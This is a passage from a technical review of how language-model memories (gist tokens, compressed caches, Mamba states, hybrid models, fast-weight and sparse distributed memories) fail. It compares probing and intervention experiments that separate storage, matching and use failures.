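| 8 | 19.2% | 39.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 10.0% |

The two decoders differ so much that neither score measures how much the gist tokens hold. The larger decoder may extract more, but it is also a better model of English, so it can guess missing words from their neighbours. Giving it the gist tokens of another passage would show how much it can guess. Both decoders did much worse as compression increased, which supports Deng and colleagues' view that detail is lost in the gist tokens. The loss was greatest for unexpected details. With eight tokens per gist token, the compressed model recalled a hidden word 50.7 percent of the time if the word fitted the topic of the surrounding text, and 35.8 percent if it didn't.

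The vectors are probably large enough to hold the missing fact. In *Memory Tokens* (2025), a language model reproduced about 200 tokens exactly from a single vector adjusted for that one text. Better training can also help. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) describes a compressor whose results closely match those of a model given the uncompressed text.

Content can also survive compression in a form that the next model can't read. Li (2026), in *ReconSpan*, compressed about ten tokens into each vector and tested the result on the LAMBADA word-prediction task. A Llama model trained to read the vectors directly got 10.0 percent right, compared with 5.5 percent when given another passage's vectors. When a decoder first turned the vectors back into words, Llama got 72.5 percent right, close to its 75.8 percent with the original text. Training on the task itself raised Llama's score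 from reading the vectors directly to 20.1 percent. Yet Llama could name the topic of a news article from the vectors about as well as from the text, so it mostly had trouble with exact details. The comparison isn't perfect, because the encoder processed each chunk separately for the decoder, while the vectors that Llama read directly also contained information from earlier chunks.

The result of a decoding test also depends on which model does the decoding. xRAG compresses a whole passage into one vector. Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, prompted the language model that normally receives this vector to write out the original passage. It reproduced only about a quarter of the named entities. Because the test relies on that model's ability to read the vector, the missing names may be absent from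 the vector, or present but unreadable to the model.

Belikova, Rozhevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained probes to predict when xRAG would fail on questions that the model had answered correctly with the full text. They call these failures "overflow" and describe them as cases where the vector no longer contains enough information. But they count any wrong answer on these questions as overflow, so the probes predict errors without showing whether the vector lost the content or the model failed to read it. They scored 0.65 to 0.69 with the compressed passage alone and 0.70 to 0.73 with the question added, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

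Systems that shorten a cache by deleting entries need no probe to check for losses, because the program can log what it deletes. *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics* (2026) uses this to split the chance of failure, F, according to whether every copy of the answer has been erased, E:

P(F) = P(F | E) P(E) + P(F | not E) P(not E)

Under extreme compression, most failures came from the first term. At moderate levels, some failures occurred even though the relevant tokens had survived.

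### The right block and no right answers

Bochkov (2026), in *Beyond the Parameter Monolith*, measured storage, search and answering separately in one system. The system compresses documents in blocks of 64 tokens. A search component then finds a block, and a language model reads it to answer a question. In a sample of 2,910 blocks, the system's own decoder rebuilt 74.97 percent of the tokens correctly but rebuilt only one block without a mistake. If errors were independent, a three-token answer would be rebuilt correctly about 42 percent of the time, so many answers should have been available.

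The search ranked the right block first in about 97.7 percent of cases, although the task was easier than usual because the search terms came partly from the source text and its recorded positions. Even so, none of the model's answers exactly matched the correct one.

The model's predictions suggest why. Its average error on the correct answer was 7.25 nats per token without any block, 6.77 with the wrong block and 6.69 with the right one. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a block to read, even the wrong one. An error of 6.69 nats means the model typically gave each correct token a probability of about 1 in 800.

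In a separate test, Bochkov changed how the model received the block. With one vector repeated at every position, the model predicted 12 percent of the answer's tokens correctly, given the correct preceding tokens. With a separate decoded vector for each position, it predicted 49 percent. Even when Bochkov supplied information about the answer directly, accuracy reached only 55 percent. So most of the wrong answers are probably use failures, along with some loss in storage.

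The arithmetic part of the system shows the same thing without any loss in storage. A program always calculated the right result, but the language model wrote the correct number only 8.6 percent of the time when it received that result as one repeated vector.

### Models that locate an answer they don't give

With an ordinary attention cache, the useful question is whether the model found the right entry. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 key-value pairs and asked for one value. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the state of the prompt's last token to predict which pair held the answer. Wherever that pair was in the list, at least one layer's probe identified it almost perfectly, even at positions where the models often answered wrongly. When the models had to find an answer in 30 documents, the best probe was again more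 accurate than the models' answers.

Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell". The probe found only the answer's position, though. A model could encode that pair 57 is the right one and still fail to copy its value. These errors therefore look more like use failures than matching errors, but the probe doesn't show whether the value ever reached the last token. Timing also seems to matter, since in the document task the models answered less accurately when the probes located the document best at a later layer.

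*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found a similar gap when models were asked to identify the step where an AI agent went wrong. On one set of logs, a probe inside a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the step 47.6 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were correct only 14.3 percent of the time with the best prompt.

In both studies the probe was trained on the task, so it may have learned to combine clues that the model never combines. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could decode properties that a model didn't need for its task. A pair's position could likewise be present in the last token's state without affecting the answer.

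## Changing the memory or its inputs to find the cause

Traces and probes provide correlational evidence, because a model may not use the slots it read or the facts a probe finds. An intervention can test for a cause. The experimenter repairs one stage, leaves the others unchanged, and reruns the model to see whether the answer is now correct.

### Repairing one stage at a time

When the model puts the Leeds train on platform 3, one can try to repair the error by replacing the query with the correct (3, 1), putting the Leeds entry back into memory, or replacing what the read returned with the correct (8.8, 1.2).

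| Repair | Matching error | Storage failure | Use failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the query | "7" | still "3" | still "3" |
| Restore the entry | still "3" | "7" | still "3" |
| Correct the returned vector | "7" | "7" | still "3" |

The third repair bypasses both the query and the contents, so it can't distinguish a matching error from a storage failure. If the query and the entry are both faulty, neither of the first two repairs works alone, and someone who tries them one at a time might wrongly rule out both faults.

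*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses this problem for activation patching, a common intervention that runs a model on two similar prompts and copies some internal values from one run into the other. Copying from a successful run into a failing one tests whether those values are sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary. Only the necessity test finds both components when an answer needs two at once, and only the sufficiency test finds both when either is enough. Some models also have backup components that take over when another one fails. In one study the paper cites, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so damaging a component can make it look much less important than it is.

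A repair also needs a control, because any change to the input might help. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) reports a test of AI agents that need an earlier result they can no longer see. Without help, the agents were right 11.3 percent of the time, mostly by luck. Restoring the missing result raised accuracy to 100 percent for all four models. As a control, the experimenters inserted other material of the same length, and accuracy fell to zero.

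The repair must also not ruin a model that already answers correctly. Aquino-Michaels's query substitution failed this check. Interventions can push a model into states it never reaches on its own, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives tentative evidence that some methods do this. Interventions can also miss a real cause. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) warns that changing queries and keys along a single estimated direction may understate a mechanism that is spread over several directions.

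### A phonebook with the question first

Yarden and colleagues wanted to study failures that a shortage of memory couldn't explain. In the usual phonebook test the question comes last, so a model with a fixed-size state has to store every entry. They put the question first, so the model can ignore every other entry. The prompt names a person twice, tells the model to memorise that person's number, lists the phonebook, and then repeats the request. Ten random digits contain about 33 bits of information, while the state in each layer of the models they tested holds 1,048,576 values.

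The two models were versions of Mamba-2, one with 8 billion parameters for general text and one with 7.3 billion for code. Both became less accurate as the phonebook grew. The marker word "target" more than doubled the general model's accuracy on long phonebooks, though it adds at most two tokens and gives no information about the number. Accuracy still fell with length when the marker was present, but much less steeply.

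Yarden and colleagues saved the state at up to 64 points after the target entry in each of 15,000 phonebooks. They trained one linear probe per layer to identify the profession from only 20 options. Using these probes, they found weaker storage without the flag. With the flag, the probes could also recover the profession from earlier layers.

They treat these results as a correlation, not as proof of a cause. They also report the probes' accuracy over all test phonebooks together, so this figure doesn't show what the state held when the model answered wrongly.

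### Changing the gates of ten digits

Mamba updates its state h at each token like this:

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

Here x_t is the current token's representation, B_t determines how it enters the state, and A is a negative number fixed by training. The gate Δ_t is always positive and controls both terms. With A = −1, a gate of 0.01 keeps 99 percent of the old state and writes very little. A gate of 2 keeps 14 percent and writes 200 times as strongly.

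A phone number can therefore disappear because the gate is too small at its own digits or too large at later entries. If the gate is 0.001 at each of 1,000 later tokens, 37 percent of the number's contribution remains, compared with less than 1 percent if the gate is 0.005.

Yarden and colleagues copied gate values from flagged runs into unflagged ones, in all layers but only at the ten digits of the target number. Over 500 phonebooks, this raised accuracy nearly to the flagged level, and copying in the other direction lowered the flagged accuracy to the unflagged level. The gates at those ten tokens were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the flag's benefit.

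This counts as a storage failure mainly because the repair took place long before the final request. Writing the number more strongly was enough for the model to find and report it, without any improvement to the query or the later processing.

In another test they multiplied the ten gates by a constant instead of copying them. Accuracy was nearly perfect with large factors and close to zero with factors below 1. This is good evidence that the state has room for the number even without a flag. It is weaker evidence about the original fault, because a very strong entry would also be easier for a poor read to find, much as a second copy of a sentence can make up for a bad query. This objection applies less to the copied gates, since the model itself produced those values in a nearly identical prompt. The probes also help separate storage failures from poor reads, because they found less of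 the target in the unflagged state without relying on the model's own read.

### Why the gates open too late

Mamba computes each gate from the current token's representation alone. A 7 in the right phone number starts with the same representation as a 7 in any other number. Before the gate can give this 7 more weight, earlier layers have to add the information that it belongs to the person in the question, who may have been named thousands of tokens earlier.

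To find out when that happens, Yarden and colleagues trained probes at the last digit of every number to tell the target from the other entries. The probes worked after one or two layers with the flag, but without it their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten. Probes on the gate values improved later still, rising gradually over roughly ten layers from about the layer where the representations first showed the difference.

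They then repeated the copying experiment with only the first layer, then the first two, and so on. Most of the improvement came from the early and middle layers. In the earlier of these layers, the representations already separated the target perfectly from the other entries, but the gates did not yet reflect this separation. Copying whole representations, which also changes how each layer writes and reads, had much the same effect as copying the gates alone, so the gates seem to be the main problem.

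Some of the layers that matter most for storing the number have already treated it like any other entry by the time the gates respond to the question. More room would not fix this. The flag helps because it puts information about relevance next to the digits.

Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the cause is Mamba's design or its training, which mostly rewards predictions from nearby text. They tested only two models on one artificial task. Limited memory may also contribute, since accuracy with the flag still fell on longer phonebooks.

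### Why small mLSTMs led to the opposite verdict

Aquino-Michaels attributed the failures to reading, because failed mLSTMs still held about half of the values they could not produce. The two studies differ in many ways, so both conclusions could be right.

| | Mamba study | mLSTM study |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, 56 or 64 layers | 78,000 parameters, one block |
| Training | General text or code, 3 trillion tokens for the 8-billion model | About 16 million tokens of the test task |
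| What to store | One number, named in advance | Every pair |
| Distractors | Entries that look like the target | Noise tokens that are never keys or values |
| Main evidence | Copying gates restores the answer | A probe finds values the model can't produce |

Training is probably the most important difference. The large Mamba models had plenty of opportunity to learn to read their own memory. The failed mLSTMs had been stuck near chance since training began, so it isn't surprising that they couldn't read theirs.

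The tasks also differ in the information they require. An mLSTM can recognise noise from the token itself, so it needs no other information to decide what to store, whereas Mamba can recognise the right entry only by relating it to the question. The mLSTM also has only one block, so there is no long stack of layers in which a signal could arrive late.

The evidence for a storage failure in Mamba is stronger, because Yarden and colleagues restored the answers by changing what the models wrote. Aquino-Michaels did not repair a trained model in a comparable way, but did change the reading and writing rules during training. Freezing the keys at random values left the ordinary read at 3 successes in 16 runs, while a read based on exact least squares succeeded in 5 of 8. But the orthogonalised read helped only when training used it both to compute the answers and calculate the updates; with just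 one, none of 8 runs succeeded. So the better read mainly made learning easier. The two diagnoses also overlap, because the failed mLSTMs had lost or never properly stored the other half of the values.

A good way to settle this would be to train one model on both tasks and test it at several points during training. If its errors came mostly from reading at first and from writing later, the stage of training would explain much of the disagreement.

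### Supplying the right address

An experimenter can rule out matching errors by telling the model which slot to read. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes such tests, which an AI research system called Qiushi Engine ran. A memory with numbered slots stored the current state of entities, such as a key's location, and a language model used the retrieved content to predict words. In the first tests, the model received the correct slot number for every write and read.

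Two changes to the slot numbering show whether the contents matter. If they do, renumbering all reads and writes in the same way should not change the answer, but swapping slots only when the model reads should.

With correct addresses, the log-odds of the right answer over a contrasting one rose by 1.21, averaged over three training runs. Swapping slots shifted the log-odds by 2.05. If these are natural logarithms, the odds changed by factors of about 3.3 and 7.8. These shifts show that the model was using the slots, but it answered both questions in a matched pair correctly only 4.7 percent of the time.

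Strong biases from training could explain how both results are possible. Suppose the odds of the model answering "box" rather than "drawer" are 20 to 1 when the slot records that the key is in the box. If the slot records "drawer" instead, the odds fall by a factor of 7.8, to about 2.6 to 1. The model still answers "box", so it gets one question right and fails the pair.

This looks like a use failure, because the model read the correct slot and its predictions moved, but not far enough. Weak content may also have contributed, since a correct address doesn't guarantee a clear record. The next version added the retrieved content to the model's representation through a gate and trained for longer at a lower learning rate. The swap effect grew to 3.09 and accuracy on pairs rose to 13.8 percent. These gains fit a problem in the connection between memory and model, although Yang and colleagues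 point out that several things changed at once.

Finding the address from the text was a separate problem. A model that had to do this recalled none of the values that the test questions asked for. It still predicted 90.4 percent of tokens correctly, because that figure included tokens that were easy to predict.

To isolate selection, the researchers trained a reader with the addresses supplied, froze it, and then trained a separate selector to choose among four slots. The selector was right more than 99 percent of the time when the questions differed in their words or in who did what to whom, but only about 51 percent of the time when it had to choose between an entity's original and updated states. These are matching errors, because the frozen reader could retrieve whichever slot it was given. In the train example, the memory would hold both the old and new platforms, and the selector would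 pick between them almost at random.

Yang and colleagues also withdrew an early positive result. In a small test, the correct answer did not depend on which entity the question named, so a model could have scored well by always reading the first slot. They would have caught this before training if they had checked that naming a different entity changed the correct answer.

### Reading from one memory at a time

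Many recent models are hybrids with both an attention cache and a recurrent state, and a wrong answer could come from either memory. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let such models read a text, then deleted one of the two memories before asking a question. The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's scores, where 1 is perfect.

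| Task | Both memories | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Name the item at a given position in a list | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Answer in the language requested earlier | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Keep to a persona described earlier | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

None of the nine models in the study could look up a dictionary value from the state alone. Results for persona were less consistent, and two of the Falcon models did better with only the cache.

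A score of zero can also come from a software fault. Many public programs use a restored state only if the next text arrives one token at a time. When they receive a whole question at once, they ignore the state and give no error message, so the memory looks empty even though the model never had access to it. Afendulev and colleagues checked for this by running the model with the restored state and again with a state of zeros, then comparing the output scores. In one model, the largest difference was 0.0000 when the question was fed in all at once and 12.1 when it was fed in token by token.

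Deleting a memory also creates a combination that never occurs in normal use. The researchers therefore combined the cache from one text with the state from another. Each text had its own dictionary and its own instruction about which language to use. In the two smaller Qwen models and the smallest Falcon, at least 99 percent of answers gave the value from the cache's text in the language from the state's text. The figure was 87 to 89 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Falcon and about 72 percent for the largest Falcon. Both memories came from complete, ordinary texts, so damage from deletion can't explain this split between cache and state.

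The language task contains a clear use failure, in which Qwen3.5-9B could retrieve the instruction but rarely followed it. With only the cache, the model named the requested language 90 percent of the time when asked, but it answered ordinary questions in that language only 1 percent of the time.

The zeros for the recurrent state are harder to classify. Afendulev and colleagues claim only that the models can't retrieve the dictionary entries from the state, not that the state lacks them. A hybrid can rely on attention for exact lookups during training, so it may never learn to store such details in the state, or it may store some but never learn to read them. The researchers left probing the state to future work.

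A test from psychology gave some information about the memory's contents. The model reads a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and must then say whether "sleep" was on it. The table compares how often models wrongly said yes to related words like "sleep" and to unrelated words.

| Model | State only, related word | State only, unrelated word | Cache only, related word | Cache only, unrelated word |
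|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 29% | 20% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 60% | 56% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 32% | 11% |

With both memories, none of these models made the mistake. With only the state, the smaller Qwen models behaved as if they remembered the list's topic but not its words. This resembles crosstalk in a matrix memory, where several stored items can together produce a strong response to something that was never stored. The pattern is less clear in the larger models, some of which also made many false claims with only the cache.

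A second test used compound words. After reading "sunflower" and "moonlight", Qwen3.5-4B with only its state identified "sunlight" as a word from the list 32 percent of the time. When the list contained just one of the two parts, the rates were 18 and 5 percent. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts but not which ones belonged together. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen, however, the rates were 52 percent with both parts and 50 and 52 percent with one, so having both made almost no difference.

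### A limit that disappeared with different training

Interventions can also change how a model is built or trained. Boesch and Wee kept the memory at 1,024 numbers, added one ingredient at a time, and measured how well the model recalled 32 key-value pairs.

| Ingredient added | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that mixes neighbouring tokens, in Gated DeltaNet | 0.52 | 0.98 |
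| The same filter, in a small Mamba-2 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Erasing old content along a chosen key, in RWKV-7 without the filter | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| The same erasing, in RWKV-7 with the filter | 0.96 | 0.99 |

RWKV-7 is another recurrent design. The filter doesn't make the memory larger, so a lack of room alone can't explain the poor scores without it. Comparisons between complete architectures can easily miss this, because Mamba normally includes such a filter and some of the architectures it is compared with don't.

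Even this result depends partly on training. With a better learning rate, Gated DeltaNet reached 0.87 without the filter, which reduced the filter's advantage from 0.47 to about 0.13. The small Mamba-2 without the filter stayed at 0.17 or below.

Boesch and Wee tested whether the models used the pairs by shuffling which value belonged to which key and counting how often the models still gave the old value. The models rarely did, so their answers depended on the pairs in the text.

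Recurrent models failed on four pairs followed by distractors in all 45 runs, across three designs and texts of 64 to 256 tokens. But training with varied distances between the pairs and the question raised one model's score from 0.021 to 1.000 with no change to its architecture. This one success shows that the architecture doesn't make the task impossible.

Longer texts needed a more careful curriculum, a planned order of training examples from easy to hard. At 256 tokens, choosing the distances at random failed in all nine runs, but increasing them gradually worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, the gradual schedule failed in all six runs, but increasing the distance only while the model's accuracy stayed above 0.6 worked in all six. Boesch and Wee say the same method also worked in larger language models, in three of three runs with 1.7 billion parameters and two of three with 8 billion,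 though only for the symbols used in training.

Boesch and Wee attribute the scores to distractors overwriting the pairs, but the scores would look the same if the pairs had survived and the models hadn't learned to retrieve them, which is close to what Aquino-Michaels found. Memories that overwrite nothing can also fail in training. Under the varied distances, a standard form of attention scored above 0.8 in only 6 of 10 runs. The small Transformers in *State Space Attention* had solved at most half of their cases, but they solved all of them after longer pretraining on language and some changes to the training texts. So when training removes a failure, that doesn't show whether the fault was in storage or retrieval.

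Another intervention could test whether overwriting caused the failures in Boesch and Wee's models. Gated DeltaNet has a number β that sets how strongly each token writes to memory. Setting β to zero at every distractor would stop the distractors from overwriting the four pairs, though the pairs would still fade gradually. If the models then answered correctly, overwriting was the cause. If accuracy stayed at chance, the models had probably never learned to write the pairs in a usable form or to read them.

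## Whether the memory is distributed and robust

In the February version of their paper, Zhao and Jones call their fast-weight memory a robust distributed storage system and argue that "consensus across multiple slots compensates for noise in individual retrievals". Their evidence is the trace of 964876, which the model got right even though a third of the slots it read were misses.

### Four separate claims

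"Distributed" and "robust" can refer to at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The memory copies an item into several slots | A record of every write, and a check that each slot returns the item by itself |
| A read combines several slots | An access trace with weights and gates |
| The answer survives wrong slots in the read | Correct answers despite misses that carry real weight |
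| The answer survives damage to the right slots | Removal of those slots |

The second claim is true of any top-k memory with k above 1, but it doesn't imply the others. Even writing an item to several slots doesn't guarantee several copies of it. Under this memory's write rule, two equally weighted slots can end up holding c + ½v and −c + ½v, where v is the new item and c is old material that cancels when the slots are read together. The model then needs both slots to recover v, because setting the second to zero makes the read return ½c + ¼v, which is mostly old material if c and v are about the same length.

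The trace is relevant to the third claim. It can't support the fourth, because nobody damaged the hits.

### How seven slots out of sixteen can win

At the first digit of 964876, 7 of the 16 slots were hits. Suppose that each slot casts one vote for a digit. The right digit then wins unless seven or more of the nine misses vote for the same wrong digit. If the misses' votes were spread independently and at random over the nine wrong digits, that would happen only about once in 18,000 reads.

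The misses are unlikely to be independent, because one query selects all eight slots in a layer. A query that drifts towards another needle can pick up several of that needle's slots at once, all favouring the same wrong digit. If this gave a wrong digit the majority in 5 percent of reads, the vote would fail at least 5 percent of the time, even if independent misses rarely coincided.

Shared errors quickly reduce the benefit of averaging. By a standard formula, if n errors are equally large and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. With ρ = 0.3, eight slots are equivalent to 2.6 independent slots, and sixteen are equivalent to only 2.9.

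Product keys probably strengthen these correlations, because slots that share a sub-key tend to be selected together. Dividing a slot number in the trace by 512 gives the position of its first sub-key, and the remainder gives the position of the second. For example, at the first digit, the eight slots in layer 10, none of which was a hit, used only two sub-keys from the second codebook, and six shared the same one.

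All seven hits were in layer 2. The imbalance continues throughout the answer:

| Digit to produce | Hits out of 8 in layer 2 | Hits out of 8 in layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 |

Layer 2 was right in 44 of 48 slots and layer 10 in 20 of 48. Seven out of sixteen therefore combines a nearly unanimous read in one layer with a completely wrong one in the other, even though it looks like a narrow win.

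The misses at the first digit disagreed with one another. Two held the 8 that begins another needle in the text, one held a 5 from a needle in a different text, and five held ordinary words. The last held the 9 that begins 930401, also from a different text, and should count as a hit by the paper's definition, though the trace doesn't label it as one. No wrong digit appeared more than twice, so the example fits the consensus claim. But the trace doesn't include the gates, so the answer may instead have survived layer 10's bad read because the gate there was nearly closed. Ordinary attention could probably also reach this needle.

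### Weighted vectors instead of votes

A real read averages vectors, so it can give the wrong answer even when most slots are correct. If seven correct slots have weights of 0.06 each, their total is 0.42, and a single wrong slot with the remaining 0.58 outweighs them. Longer vectors also affect the average more than shorter ones. A slot filled from "pie-in-the-sky" may add noise without favouring any digit.

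The average then passes through the gate and the rest of the network. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* suggests that a memory needs layers above it to process and combine what it returns. In its experiments, the memory helped most in the fourth or fifth of six layers. Any consensus may therefore form partly in the later layers, which a list of slots doesn't cover.

### Where the averaging idea comes from

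The classic model of such a memory is sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva introduced in 1988. Kanerva (1992), in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, gives an example with a million slots, each with a fixed random address of 1,000 bits. To store a 1,000-bit word at a given address, the memory activates every slot whose own address differs from it in at most 447 bits, which is 445 slots on average. Each slot has one counter for each bit of the word, and writing raises the counter in every active slot by one if the bit is 1 and lowers it by one if the bit is 0. A read takes a majority vote on each bit by adding up that bit's counters across the active slots and returning 1 if the sum is positive.

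Suppose the memory holds 10,000 words. For any bit of the target, the sum contains 445 copies of the right value. Each of the other words shares an average of 0.2 active slots with the target, so together they add about 2,000 unrelated bits. These are equally likely to be +1 or −1, and most of them cancel. Kanerva estimates the variance of the sum as

pM (1 + pT (1 + p²M))

where M is the number of slots, T the number of stored words, and p the chance that an address activates a given slot. Here p is 0.000445, which gives a standard deviation of about 53. The signal of 445 is more than eight times as large.

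The same formula predicts what damage would do, because deleting slots at random leaves an ordinary memory with fewer slots.

| Slots remaining | Signal | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445 | 53 | 8.4 |
| Half | 222 | 36 | 6.1 |
| One tenth | 45 | 16 | 2.8 |

Even with nine tenths of the slots gone, only about 2 bits in 1,000 would be wrong. All four claims hold for this memory.

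These results hold because the stored words are random. If 60 percent of the 2,000 unrelated bits shared the wrong value, they would contribute a net 400 against the signal of 445, and ordinary variation would often reverse the result. *The Kanerva Machine* (2018) notes that Kanerva's performance bounds depend on this randomness assumption, which restricts where the model applies. Needles with the same format don't meet the assumption because they are far from random.

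Kanerva credits Kohonen and Reuhkala (1978) with combining multiple copies and a majority rule. The fast-weight memory keeps little of Kanerva's design except the averaging. It reads 8 slots per layer, compared with 445 in Kanerva's example. It also has no threshold that turns a noisy sum into a clean bit, and it doesn't add a full copy of the item to each slot.

### How many tokens share a slot

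Zhao and Jones measured how evenly the memory uses its slots in stretches of 32,768 tokens. Each token accesses eight slots, so a stretch makes 262,144 accesses, or one per slot if they are spread perfectly evenly. The collision rate is the share of accesses that go to slots used more than once in the stretch. Coverage is the share of slots used at least once. The table gives their results on LAMBADA text and calculated values for random access.

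| Version of the memory | Collision rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 slots per token | 83.1% | 32.1% |
| Without the addressing loss | 94.9% | 12.0% |
| Without the lookahead target | 82.4% | 33.1% |
| One query, 32 slots | 95.3% | 64.1% |
| Four heads, 8 slots each | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Random access, 8 slots per token | 63% | 63% |

The addressing loss, the training objective that rewards even use of the sub-keys, makes accesses much more even, but the standard memory still concentrates them more than random selection would. About 40,000 slots receive 218,000 of the accesses, or between five and six each on average. Without the addressing loss, the shared slots receive about 14 each.

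Collisions make it harder to trace a slot's content to its source, because a log of the latest writes records only one of the five or six tokens that may have changed it. They also weaken redundancy, because one later write can damage two facts that share slots. Some collisions are harmless, since a repeated phrase may write nearly the same content to the same slots, but these still count toward the collision rate.

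More even use doesn't guarantee a better memory. Removing the lookahead target made access slightly more even, but it was the most harmful change.

### Reading more slots

If consensus makes the answers reliable, reading 32 slots should help. In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, where only training fills the slots, more heads or a larger k improved predictions and brought more slots into use. For the fast-weight memory, Zhao and Jones report only slight improvements on some tasks, and they found that performance differences between the 8-slot and 32-slot versions didn't follow the differences in slot use.

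The four-head version is the more interesting of the two because separate queries should make more independent errors than one query with a longer list. It brought no large gain, which is mild evidence against a strong consensus effect. The evidence is only mild because each version was trained with its own number of slots, and reading more slots weakens each write. With an open gate, one write removes an eighth of the error when eight slots have equal weights, but only a thirty-second when 32 do. This weaker writing may have offset the benefit of averaging over more slots.

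Zhao and Jones chose eight slots to balance performance and efficiency. In training, the four-head version processed about 19 percent fewer samples per second than the standard version, but the version with one query and 32 slots was almost as fast as the standard version.

### Freezing or switching off the whole memory

The memory normally carries over from one 4,096-token segment to the next, so it can help with documents that span several segments. This fits the earlier finding that freezing its values and sub-keys hurts predictions most on long documents.

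The freezing test is good evidence that the model uses what it writes, but not that storage is distributed, because a memory that kept each fact in a single slot would fail in the same way. The same applies to the test in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, where disabling the whole Engram module damaged factual recall much more than reading comprehension.

### How many slots hold a fact

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many slots a single fact involves. It uses a memory layer, a design that *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) expanded to 128 billion memory parameters. Training normally fills the slots, which then stay fixed, but Lin and colleagues taught a finished model new facts by continuing to train only a few of them. Their memory had a million slots, and every token read 128 of them,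 32 in each of four heads.

They chose the slots with TF-IDF, a score from document search that favours words common in one document but rare elsewhere. For a slot i, the score is

(share of the current accesses that go to i) × log((B + 1) / (B_i + 1))

B is the number of background batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and B_i is the number of those batches that use slot i. A slot with 1 percent of the current accesses scores 0.046 if nine background batches use it, and zero if all 1,000 do. This scoring protects slots the model needs for general purposes.

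The model learned 1,000 facts one after another, with 500 trainable slots at each step. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11 percent. Training all the weights lowered the score by 89 percent, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices, lowered it by 71 percent.

Lin and colleagues identified the slots behind a fact by taking those that the model read for every paraphrase of the fact and for the question about it. This "core set" typically had 100 to 500 slots. They then checked how few slots they could train and still have the model answer correctly.

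| Fact | Slots in the core set | Trained slots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a swimmer's ban | 477 | 25 |
| Name of the cat in the series *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| First US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

Lin and colleagues use the size of the core set to indicate how many slots a fact is distributed across. That size probably overstates the number, because the set can include slots that the model reads for grammar or for the general topic. The smaller numbers show that a fact can fit into a few slots when training can change only those slots, and 25 is less than a fifth of the number that one token reads.

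Where a new fact goes also depends partly on how the researcher scores slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) compares TF-IDF with another scoring method and reports that the choice affects how well the model retains earlier abilities.

These counts don't show whether the model could still recall the fact if some slots were damaged. With this method, it would be easy to test that by resetting some of the 25 trained slots to their earlier values and asking the question again. The slots would hold redundant information if the model still answered correctly after any five were reset. If resetting one slot made the model fail, the fact would be spread out but fragile.

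### What removal tests have found

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) reports one of the better-controlled removal tests. The models learned roughly 40,000 artificial facts and had a memory of 128 experts, small networks that act as large slots. A router picked two experts at each read, but for a given fact one of them usually received 93 to 98 percent of the weight.

Suppressing a fact's main expert at every step reduced recall from nearly perfect to 0.169 on average. Suppressing a wrong expert left recall at 1.000, and suppressing a random one left it at 0.988. These facts depended heavily on a single expert, even though every read combined two.

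Niu also deleted random portions of the experts' parameters:

| Parameters deleted | Recall of single facts | Questions that chain two facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| 25% | 0.997 | 0.524 |
| 50% | 0.791 | 0.020 |
| 75% | 0.116 | 0.001 |

The deletions in the 25 percent row barely changed recall, even though each fact depends mainly on one expert. The deletions probably thinned out every expert a little. If they had removed a quarter of the experts completely, a quarter of the facts would have lost their main site, and recall should have fallen to about 0.79. Facts therefore appear to be redundant within an expert but not across experts. The last column shows that a memory can seem robust on simple recall after it has lost much of its value for harder questions.

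Addressing can also be a single point of failure. Setting the router to zero reduced recall to 0.013, although the router has only about 0.15 percent as many parameters as the memory. In the fast-weight memory, one sub-key serves 512 slots, so changing it could affect many copies of an item at once.

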